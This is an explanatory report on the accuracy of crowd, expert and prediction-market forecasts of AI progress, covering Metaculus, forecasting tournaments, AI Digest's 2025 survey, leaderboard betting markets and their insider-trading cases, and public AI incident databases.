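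Spiro's sample has a technology category but no separate score for AI. Its questions are also older than its date range suggests, since only 60 of the 259 used to compare subjects resolved after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Spiro also tested whether Metaculus users had begun to copy chatbots, which would make their forecasts less independent. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the community moved toward the answers that language models gave. Once Spiro allowed for the community and the models both moving toward the truth, no clear influence remained. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it could easily have missed some copying.

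Metaculus reports that its Community Prediction has an average peer score of 12.9, where zero is the score of the average forecaster on the same question, and that it has consistently ranked in the site's top ten over two-year periods. The combined forecast is therefore better than nearly all the individuals who contribute to it. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that AI systems are close to the community in accuracy and that professional forecasters are still ahead. Both comparisons cover questions on all subjects, not just AI.

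Nobody appears to have published a score for Metaculus's AI questions alone that covers 2024 to 2026. The site's average across all questions is a poor substitute, because in 2023 the community's error on AI questions was about twice its error on other questions. The data are available through Metaculus's public interface, which Spiro used to download the 568 questions. A useful update would score each AI question at a fixed point, such as a quarter of the way through its lifetime, and compare the community's forecasts with a sensible base rate as well as with 50%.

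## Forecasts of AI progress against experts and trend lines

Most of Metaculus's published AI record compares the crowd with a flat guess. Forecasts of AI progress can also be compared with expert forecasts and with trend lines drawn through past results, both of which are harder to beat. Online crowds have done better against experts than one might expect. Comparing them with trend lines is more difficult because the same few data points can support very different lines.

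An early contest shows how much a forecast's score can depend on the deadline. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes on Hypermind for predicting the record scores of AI systems on four benchmarks. According to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), the crowd expected the record on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by the end of June 2022. It rose to 50.3%, but the system responsible came out on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and a forecast of no change would have beaten the crowd's.

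Paying for better forecasters made little difference. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The team gave it only about a one-in-four chance of passing 50% even by then.

Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) ranked users of Metaculus, an open forecasting site, narrowly first on MATH and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Steinhardt was just behind and Hypermind was last, with a panel of AI specialists and a group of superforecasters in between. The specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts were for 2024, so Steinhardt judged them partly by Metaculus's own newer forecasts, which favors Metaculus. Two benchmarks are also a very small sample.

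### The Persuasion Tournament

Those specialists and superforecasters had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

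| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even a well-calibrated forecaster sometimes gives a 10% chance to something that happens. Four such surprises in the same direction look like a bias, but they aren't independent. All four results depended on language models improving faster than people expected in the months before ChatGPT came out, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

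The experts' greater accuracy on AI may owe more to optimism about technology than to knowledge. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, where it made their forecasts less accurate. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

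A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse than either. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like coming 97th out of 100. This shows that a large group of non-specialists doesn't necessarily forecast well, although the sample was not an online community, since its members had not sought out the subject.

Individually, neither the superforecasters nor the experts beat a forecast of no change or a simple extension of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend.

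This result is sobering, but it covers all 38 questions, and many of those were about rare disasters that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, where simple rules are hard to beat. A forecast of "no change" can't have done well on MATH or MMLU. The tournament gives a good reason to check any forecast against a trend line, but it doesn't show that a trend line is the best way to forecast AI.

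### What 421 people who follow AI expected of 2025

The nearest thing to a scored test of an informal AI community is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which was open to anyone from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025. The organizers recruited people through X, a mailing list and their own networks, and 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025.

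The respondents were not representative of internet users. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyze the results, reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If enthusiasm and alarm inflate online forecasts, the effect should appear in this group's forecasts.

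The table compares the median forecast with "no change". Errors on percentages are in percentage points.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of "no change" | Error of the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, expert's solution = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 25.9 | 7.1 |
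| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 47.0 | 20.0 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 48.1 | 12.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 38.7 | 0.7 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $25.7 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 | 1.4 |

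The crowd's forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks and on revenue, but less accurate on public concern. "No change" was easy to beat on the benchmarks because a record score can't fall. A trend line is a fairer baseline, but someone has to decide how to draw it.

OSWorld shows the difficulty. Its record doubled from 12.24% in April 2024 to 24.5% by about December. Had it kept gaining the same number of points per month, it would have reached about 43% by the end of 2025. Had it kept doubling every eight months, it would have reached about 69%. The crowd's 60% was much better than the straight line and somewhat worse than the curve. Two data points can't show which is the right way to extend the trend. (The benchmark's developers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the start and the outcome are not strictly comparable.)

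Extrapolating the trend would probably have predicted revenue more accurately than the crowd did. The survey form included some past figures for annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, and Anthropic's from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. At the same growth rates, OpenAI would have reached about $18 billion by December 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion. The total for the three companies would have been roughly $25 billion, with an error less than half the size of the crowd's. This result also depends on the dates chosen, since extrapolating OpenAI's slower growth between June and August 2024 would have put it below $6 billion.

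Many of the respondents who explained their revenue forecasts seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. Epoch AI also considered whether people had confused annualized revenue with the year's total, and whether they had relied on a misleading starting figure, since the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Neither explains the whole miss. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome. Revenue grew almost fivefold, which even this unusually bullish group did not expect.

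### How a single announcement changed the forecasts

The crowd's most accurate forecast, for FrontierMath, was probably also its luckiest. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about a quarter of the benchmark, up from a previous record of 2%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 ranked respondents answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

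Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30 points too low before o3 was announced and around 10 points too high afterwards. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right because it combined these two groups, whose relative sizes depended on when people happened to fill in the form. People who answered after the announcement still did better than a forecast of no change, which by then was 24% and would have been off by about 17 points.

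The crowd's advantage on SWE-bench Verified nearly disappears if the baseline is the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 in the same announcement. A forecast of "no change" from that score would have missed by 9.2 points, while the crowd missed by 7.1. The organizers did not accept OpenAI's figure because o3 had five attempts at each problem and the question allowed only one. This was also the only benchmark where the crowd's forecast was too high. The crowd predicted 88% for a single model, which was ambitious because Epoch AI found that only 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had tested.

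Respondents' forecasts for Cybench, by contrast, were too low. Some thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might attract scrutiny. The survey form also gave an outdated record of 35%, because the organizers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for an older OpenAI model.

Forecasts of public concern about AI are the clearest case of the bias that skeptics would predict, because people who follow AI closely evidently overestimated how soon everyone else would start worrying about it. Each month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and about 0.4% were naming computers or technology. The median forecaster expected 2%, and a few expected more than 5% because they thought job losses or safety fears would get the public's attention.

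### Yes-or-no questions about risk

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, which ran from "low" to "critical". The median respondent put a 60% chance on the cybersecurity rating going from low to medium, and 65% on the same change for model autonomy (a model's ability to act and improve itself without people). Respondents gave a 30% chance to the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons going from medium to high. All three changes happened. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, so that question could not be scored.

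On the three questions that resolved, the crowd's Brier score was 0.26, very slightly worse than always saying 50%. Without the weapons question it would have been 0.14, which is good, so whether the crowd looks skilled depends on that one question. In May 2025 the organizers expected to void it because OpenAI had replaced its rating system the month before, but they later ruled that the answer was yes.

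Respondents could also give an 80% range for each number. Averaged over the seven numerical questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the ideal 80%. The share ran from 58% on revenue to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. These ranges were far better calibrated than the forecasts on the 16 early Metaculus questions, where the middle half of the forecast contained the answer only twice. But only about a third of respondents gave a usable range, and they were probably the more careful ones. Seven outcomes are also too few to judge calibration well, however many people forecast them.

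The respondents included well-known forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests and came 14th, so part of the crowd's success may be due to them. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmarks as those who expected them later (p = 0.39). One of the organizers, Eli Lifland, decided how the questions resolved and how to score them, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

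AI Digest ran a second survey for 2026, which closed on January 25. Nobody appears to have published interim scores, so the evidence from this community covers one year so far.

### Expert panels and AI 2027

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Two of its rounds show how quickly expert forecasts can become outdated.

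In late 2025, the median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the record on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems at that time, so moving from 14% to 33% took about three more correct answers. GPT-5.2 had solved five of the problems, and the leading earlier models had solved three between them.

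METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a starting figure of 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Similarly, Planned Obsolescence reports that by early March, Cotra's January forecast for the whole of 2026, which used the same measure at a 50% success rate, already looked too low.

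FrontierMath allows a rough comparison between this panel and the self-selected crowd. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast a record of 32% at the end of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he says this was more bullish than most of the panel. AI Digest's respondents had answered at least six months earlier, and their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%. The record was 40.7% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The online crowd was clearly more accurate, and its luck with the pooled median doesn't explain that, because even the respondents who overshot after o3 were much closer than the panel.

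The crowd probably won on this question because its bias suited the period. People who sign up for an AI survey through X tend to expect rapid progress, and progress was rapid. The same kind of crowd would have forecast badly in a year when AI stalled, so its win does not establish that it understood mathematics benchmarks better than the specialists did.

The AI Futures Project, a small expert group that expected even faster progress, published the detailed scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. The group estimated that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. It averaged its results by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75% instead.

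The scenario had the record on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The record reached 74.5%, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate. The group forecast revenue well, predicting about $18 billion for OpenAI, which earned about $20 billion. A later update put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and by September 2026 revenue had overtaken the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by then, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

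In October 2026, Todd ranked forecasters over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. Todd suggests that when a leader said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked fairly well. That rule fits one period in hindsight, and company leaders have an interest in making their products sound imminent.

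The comparison rests heavily on a few quantities that sped up together, so the people who predicted the fastest progress mostly did best. Todd lists some exceptions. Most forecasters correctly expected little visible effect on economic growth or employment, and Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd attributes these misses partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or give way to the older, slower trend. Todd often forecast something halfway between, but the faster trend continued. Todd also assumed that benchmark scores would rise by constant amounts, when they rose more like constant multiples, so that going from 2% to 4% took about as long as going from 10% to 20%. Using the newer trend and constant multiples would have improved the forecasts. But in early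 2025 that was one of several reasonable ways to extend the trend, so it is unfair to test forecasters against whichever one later proved most accurate, because they had to choose beforehand.

### Researchers and unsolved mathematics

AI researchers have an uneven record as forecasters. In a 2016 survey, 352 of them estimated dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which looked back at the survey after ChatGPT's release, judged that they had got the overall pace "just right", though that average hid large misses in both directions. AI could already write high school essays, sooner than the researchers had forecast, but it still couldn't fold laundry, which they had expected it to do by then.

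Researchers' dates for more distant events depend heavily on the wording of the question. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for automating all labor. That 69-year gap is strangely long, even though companies might take a while to adopt such machines. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check dates like these against.

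Todd describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the caliber of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. OpenAI published a solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, decades before that median, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other significant open problems.

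The result came 28 years before the median date of 2054 and less than two years after the survey. That median still leaves some chance of success by 2026, so the result doesn't prove that every researcher forecast badly. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the advances in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but one success among so many public predictions is weak evidence of skill.

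Metaculus users came closer than the researchers but were still years off. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows a median date of December 2035 and about a 26% chance of a date before 2030. The comparison is loose, because only 17 people had forecast and they could update their answers, while the researchers answered once. The Metaculus question was also harder to satisfy, because the AI has to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof. The September result therefore can't settle the question until a journal publishes it.

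### Scores too low, events too high

These results seem to contradict the Tel Aviv team's finding that crowds give technology events too high a probability. If people expect too much of technology, they should also overestimate benchmark scores, but most of the groups described here underestimated them.

The likely explanation is that the two kinds of question ask for different things. A benchmark question usually asks for the best score that anyone has achieved. Suppose five labs each have a 40% chance of passing some mark by December. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 92%, and a forecaster who pictures one typical lab will guess much too low. (Real labs use similar methods and tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 40%.)

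Questions about technology events more often depend on one company doing one thing on time. If a product launch takes four steps, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on schedule, all four will do so only 66% of the time. A forecaster who imagines the plan going normally will overestimate the chance of an on-time launch, and news coverage makes the plan easy to imagine.

Earlier results mostly fit this account. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the Olympiad question, which counted success by any AI developer. At least one early Metaculus question resolved negatively only because it also required publication in a journal. Open Philanthropy's tournament review also found that the crowd's forecasts of benchmark scores were too low.

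The AI Digest crowd was almost exactly right about FrontierMath but expected only about half of the revenue that three companies went on to earn. That doesn't fit the simpler explanation that AI gets better at tests quickly but is slow to become useful. OpenAI's risk ratings don't fit neatly either, since respondents gave the weapons rating only a 30% chance even though the questions named a single company. As with the benchmarks, though, any one of OpenAI's models could trigger the change, and OpenAI kept releasing better ones.

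A reader of an AI forum could use the distinction as a rough correction, since a prediction like "some lab will pass this test by June" is probably more likely to come true than forum members think, and one like "this lab will ship this product by June" is probably less likely. None of these studies shows how large either correction should be, and the evidence for the upward one comes from a few years in which AI progress was speeding up.

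## Betting markets on AI companies and models

People can bet on whether any lab will reach a milestone or whether a particular company will do something by a deadline. What a price means depends on the contract's exact terms and on who is trading, since some traders may already know the outcome. Even so, the prices look more precise than anything a forum or survey produces.

### What people bet on

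The largest AI markets appear to be the monthly ones on Polymarket, where people bet on which company will have the best model at the end of the month. Kalshi sells a similar contract on individual models, and another on which companies will hold first place at some point in the year. In mid-2026, Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* listed Kalshi prices of 51% for OpenAI, 28% for Meta and 23% for xAI. These add up to 102% because more than one company can lead during the year.

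People also bet on launches and business deals. Kubinec's *Prediction markets* reports that in late December 2025, Polymarket bettors gave a 49% chance that OpenAI would launch GPT-6 by the end of June and a 33% chance that it would sell shares to the public by the end of 2026. They also gave a 36% chance that someone would buy Anthropic within the year. Kubinec took this last price as a sign that bettors were irrational, because the company's enormous valuation made a purchase very difficult. A bet against a sale cost about 64 cents per dollar of payout, so it would have earned 56% in a year if no sale happened. Such a large potential return suggests that few serious traders were paying attention.

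Other contracts depend on whether a model reaches a set score. Accrue's *Chatbot Arena how high will AI score by December 31* lists five of these for 2026, with $95,000 in total trades. On Manifold, a play-money market, users write their own questions, including ones too obscure or vague for an exchange. CoinRithm's *Will Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind voluntarily act* shows a question about whether the three labs will follow a presidential order on AI throughout 2026.

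### From price to payout

In Polymarket's monthly contract for February 2026, for example, the winner was the company whose model had the highest score on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on February 28, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February?*. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model.

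Suppose someone paid $40 for 100 "yes" shares in Anthropic, at an invented price of 40 cents each. Anthropic had the top score at noon, so each share paid $1 and the buyer made a $60 profit. Someone who bought Google shares lost the full amount they paid. Either could have sold earlier, so some traders probably cared more about how the price would move than about who would win.

The market had $22.5 million in trades, including $4.1 million on Google and $3.8 million on Anthropic. Anthropic's last listed price change was a 1.6-cent rise to one dollar, so its shares were probably trading at about 98 cents shortly before the payout. That price shows little forecasting skill, because anyone can check the leaderboard throughout the month. Scoring these markets on their final prices would make bettors look almost perfect.

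Earlier prices are a better test. In late December, bettors gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March and a 65% chance at the end of June. Google won the January contract, but Anthropic won February's. By mid-June, Struct's *Will Mistral have the best AI model at the end of November* showed Anthropic's price for the end of June at 88%, which left at most about 12% for Google. The December bettors had mostly assumed that the leader would stay ahead, which is close to a "no change" forecast. That forecast would also have missed the switch between January and February.

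### Betting on a leaderboard

The December prices came from bets on the order of a table on one website at noon on a certain day. Kubinec described them much more broadly in the headline, as showing that bettors expected Google to win the 2026 AI race.

That ranking shows little about how fast AI is advancing. If every company's models improved equally, the ranking and the fair prices would stay the same. The winner may also be barely better than the runner-up. On a standard Elo scale, which Arena scores resemble, a ten-point lead means voters prefer the leading model about 51.4% of the time, yet the contract pays out in full. A company that gives its strongest model only to selected customers can also lose to one that releases everything.

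The markets also depend on Arena's settings. With "style control" on, Arena adjusts for features such as the length and formatting of answers, which can sway voters. Polymarket ran two versions of the November 2025 market. The version with style control off had $7.5 million in trades, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November*, and the version with it on had $924,000, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November*.

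Contracts also differ in how they handle ties. Several use Arena's "Rank (UB)", which gives two models the same rank when there aren't enough votes to separate them statistically, so ties for first place can easily happen. The rules in the table come from the contract pages, including Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* and Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*.

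| Contract | What decides it | What happens in a tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polymarket, February 2026 | Highest score at noon | The company first in the alphabet wins |
| Polymarket, June 2026 | Highest rank at noon | Unrounded score, then the alphabet |
| Kalshi, single model | Highest rank at 10 a.m. | Score, then number of votes, then earlier release |
| Robinhood, end of 2025 | Highest rank | Every option pays "no" |

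If there is a 30% chance of a tie for first, the fair prices of all the options on the Robinhood contract would add up to 70 cents, while on the others they would add up to a dollar. A crowd with the same beliefs about AI should therefore produce different prices on different exchanges.

### How $120 can move a price

Most betting markets are small. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) reports a median of $5,817 in trades across all 435,672 Polymarket markets settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Some AI contracts are far smaller, such as *Will Z.ai have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?*, for which Struct shows $85 in trades among seven people.

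In a market this thin, a small order can change the price a lot. Imagine a contract where the best offer to buy is 18 cents and other traders are offering these shares for sale:

| Shares for sale | Price | Cost of buying all of them | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 22 cents | $22.00 | $22.00 |
| 150 | 25 cents | $37.50 | $59.50 |
| 200 | 30 cents | $60.00 | $119.50 |
| 300 | 38 cents | $114.00 | $233.50 |

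The midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell is 20%. Someone who spends $119.50 buys all the shares in the first three rows, which raises the midpoint to 28%. If that person then buys one more share and the site displays the last trade, it shows a price of 38%. Moving the midpoint as far in a market with 100 times as many shares on offer would cost about $12,000.

The stunt costs less than it seems because the buyer keeps the shares. If the true chance is 20%, the 450 shares are worth $90 on average, so making the event look much more likely has a net cost of about $30. Other traders can bring the price back down by offering cheaper shares, but they may not bother for days because there is so little money to be made.

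Manifold's software always offers to trade, but small bets can still move its prices. In a simple version of its method, the software holds a pool of "yes" and "no" shares and keeps the product of the two numbers constant. The probability is the number of "no" shares divided by the total. With 200 "yes" and 50 "no" shares, the probability is 20% and the product is 10,000. A bet of 50 on "yes" adds 50 shares to each side, and the software then pays out "yes" shares until the product is 10,000 again. That leaves 100 of each, which raises the probability to 50%.

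A large trading total doesn't mean that many people have thought about the question. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* shows $29.0 million in trades, but more than half was on two companies that finished far from first, China's Meituan ($7.5 million) and France's Mistral ($7.3 million). Google, the winner, attracted $1.7 million. The listing doesn't explain why, but traders may have bet against companies with almost no chance of winning for a tiny, nearly safe return, or traded back and forth to raise their activity totals. In either case, the $5.9 million traded on Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is a better measure of the money behind the forecast.

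### Bets that came just before the news

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2. In the week before, a few Polymarket accounts had bet that the company would release a new model by December 13, and four of them together made over $13,000, according to The Information. Kubinec doubted that anyone with access to OpenAI's plans would risk a job there for a few thousand dollars.

But at least one OpenAI employee did take a risk of this kind. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. OpenAI did not name the person or describe the trades, so nothing connects the dismissal to GPT-5.2.

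According to the same report, the financial data company Unusual Whales analyzed bets on OpenAI events since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets (the accounts that hold users' money) as suspected insider trades. It based this on factors such as wallet age, trading history and bet size. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Another new wallet made over $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as OpenAI's chief executive after the board removed him in 2023, and never bet again.

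The browser bets are the most suspicious, because $309,486 is a lot for newcomers to risk on a launch date. The rest is harder to judge because new wallets are common on a site whose daily users more than tripled in a year, and the report doesn't include the number of similar wallets that bet on OpenAI events and lost. Anyone who searches thousands of accounts for lucky timing will find some. Bettors can also learn about launches from public hints, and the 13 wallets could have belonged to one person.

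### Charges and company rules

The largest case so far involves Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer who allegedly risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon" and made about $1.2 million. The Justice Department announced the charges in May 2026 in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. The bets were about Google's yearly list of popular searches, not AI, but Dubach writes in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the same account had earlier made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention those earlier bets.

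Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* reports that internet users had already picked out AlphaRaccoon as a likely insider and that their work informed the government's investigation. In September, Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

Enforcement has since widened. In August, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) described the exchange reporting its own users. Polymarket's chief executive had earlier called it "a good thing" for people to have an edge over the market, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Kalshi's rules for its AI contracts bar anyone with important non-public information from trading, along with employees of the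 organization that runs the leaderboard.

Employers were slower to act. In March 2026, the news site Semafor asked more than 100 companies about their policies and found that few had explicit rules on prediction markets. OpenAI was one of the exceptions, but its policy bars only bets where inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, so employees can presumably still make other bets. In November, Apple formally restricted betting by staff and contractors, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

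### Whether insiders improve the forecast

Defenders of insider trading on prediction markets argue that these markets exist to uncover information. If an engineer knows confidentially that a launch is set for Thursday and buys until the price reaches 95%, everyone else gets a better forecast. Hayek made the same argument about prices in general, which he said communicate knowledge scattered among many people.

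The main objection to letting insiders such as engineers bet is that other traders lose money to them. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and a trader offers to buy or sell shares that pay $1 if it happens. If 10% of customers are insiders who always pick the right side and the rest choose at random, 55% of the people buying "yes" will be right. To break even, the trader has to charge buyers 55 cents and can pay sellers only 45 cents. With 40% insiders, the prices become 70 and 30 cents. Ordinary bettors who pay 70 cents for a share worth 50 cents on average soon stop betting.

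Dubach compares this to George Akerlof's 1970 account of used-car markets, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones pay less, and owners of good cars stop selling. Dubach also quotes the economist Eric Zitzewitz, who says prediction markets "require loads of uninformed investors to function". If they leave, the insiders have nobody to win money from, and the price becomes less informative even on questions with no insiders.

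The financial columnist Matt Levine makes a different objection, which Dubach also describes. Traders are supposed to look for information that others lack, but they do wrong when they use an employer's or a government's information without permission. A market that pays for such information also rewards leaks. An employee with some control over a launch could even delay it to win a bet, and the price would be accurate only because a bettor had changed the outcome.

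The objections to insider betting seem stronger for contracts on launch dates, because the public gains little from learning about a new model two days early. The case for allowing it would be more persuasive for a contract on whether a company is hiding a dangerous fault, but an employee who knows of such a fault can report it without betting.

### What a price on AI means

The number of insiders probably depends on who decides the outcome. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective argues that political markets are most at risk when a small group inside an institution makes the decision, because its members and staff know the outcome before the public does. Markets on AI launches fit that description. Markets on leaderboard rankings fit it less well because thousands of visitors cast the votes, although a company's staff know when its next model will join.

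The group also counted "longshot" bets, those of at least $2,500 at a price of 35 cents or less. Overall, 14% of them won, broadly in line with their prices, but in military markets 52% won. Political markets as a whole had the second-highest rate of nine categories, at 25%, behind culture, so the rate for technology must have been below 25%. This is some evidence against widespread insider betting on technology, but the category covers much more than AI launches, and the count leaves out smaller bets, including many that employees might make.

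A launch price that jumps from 20% to 80% overnight may therefore reflect one person who knows the date, followed by people copying that person's trades. Polymarket's records are public, and Dubach reports that programmers have built bots to follow suspected insiders. A price set this way may well be right, but it would not be evidence that a crowd can forecast AI. Nobody can leak the answer to a question such as who will lead a year from now. The charges in 2026 may also scare off some insiders, which would make later launch prices less accurate than earlier ones.

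The large calibration studies did not score AI markets separately. A direct test would take the monthly leaderboard contracts, record each company's price 30 days and seven days before the payout, and compare the prices' Brier scores with those of a forecast that the current leader will win. It would also need to group the contracts by the amount bet on the real contenders, leaving out the millions bet on companies like Meituan.

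## Forecasting AI incidents

Forecasts of AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, are harder to settle than bets on a leaderboard, which can be checked against a public table at a stated time. An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, connects it to an AI system and reports it. Companies readily publish good benchmark scores but have reasons to say little about accidents. A forecaster therefore has to predict both whether an incident will happen and whether it will become public before the question closes. People also disagree about what counts as a serious incident, and such incidents are rare, so it is hard to tell skill from luck.

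### Records that could settle a question

The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced collection of harms and near misses from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group the reports about one event under a numbered incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. On November 16, 2026, the newest entry on its front page was number 1828.

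The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies on software instead of volunteers, as described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on those that involve AI. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible harm) and unrelated events. The models then sort the individual articles the same way, and each event takes the label that most of its articles received. Finally, software merges events that look like duplicates. The monitor collects articles on each event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry.

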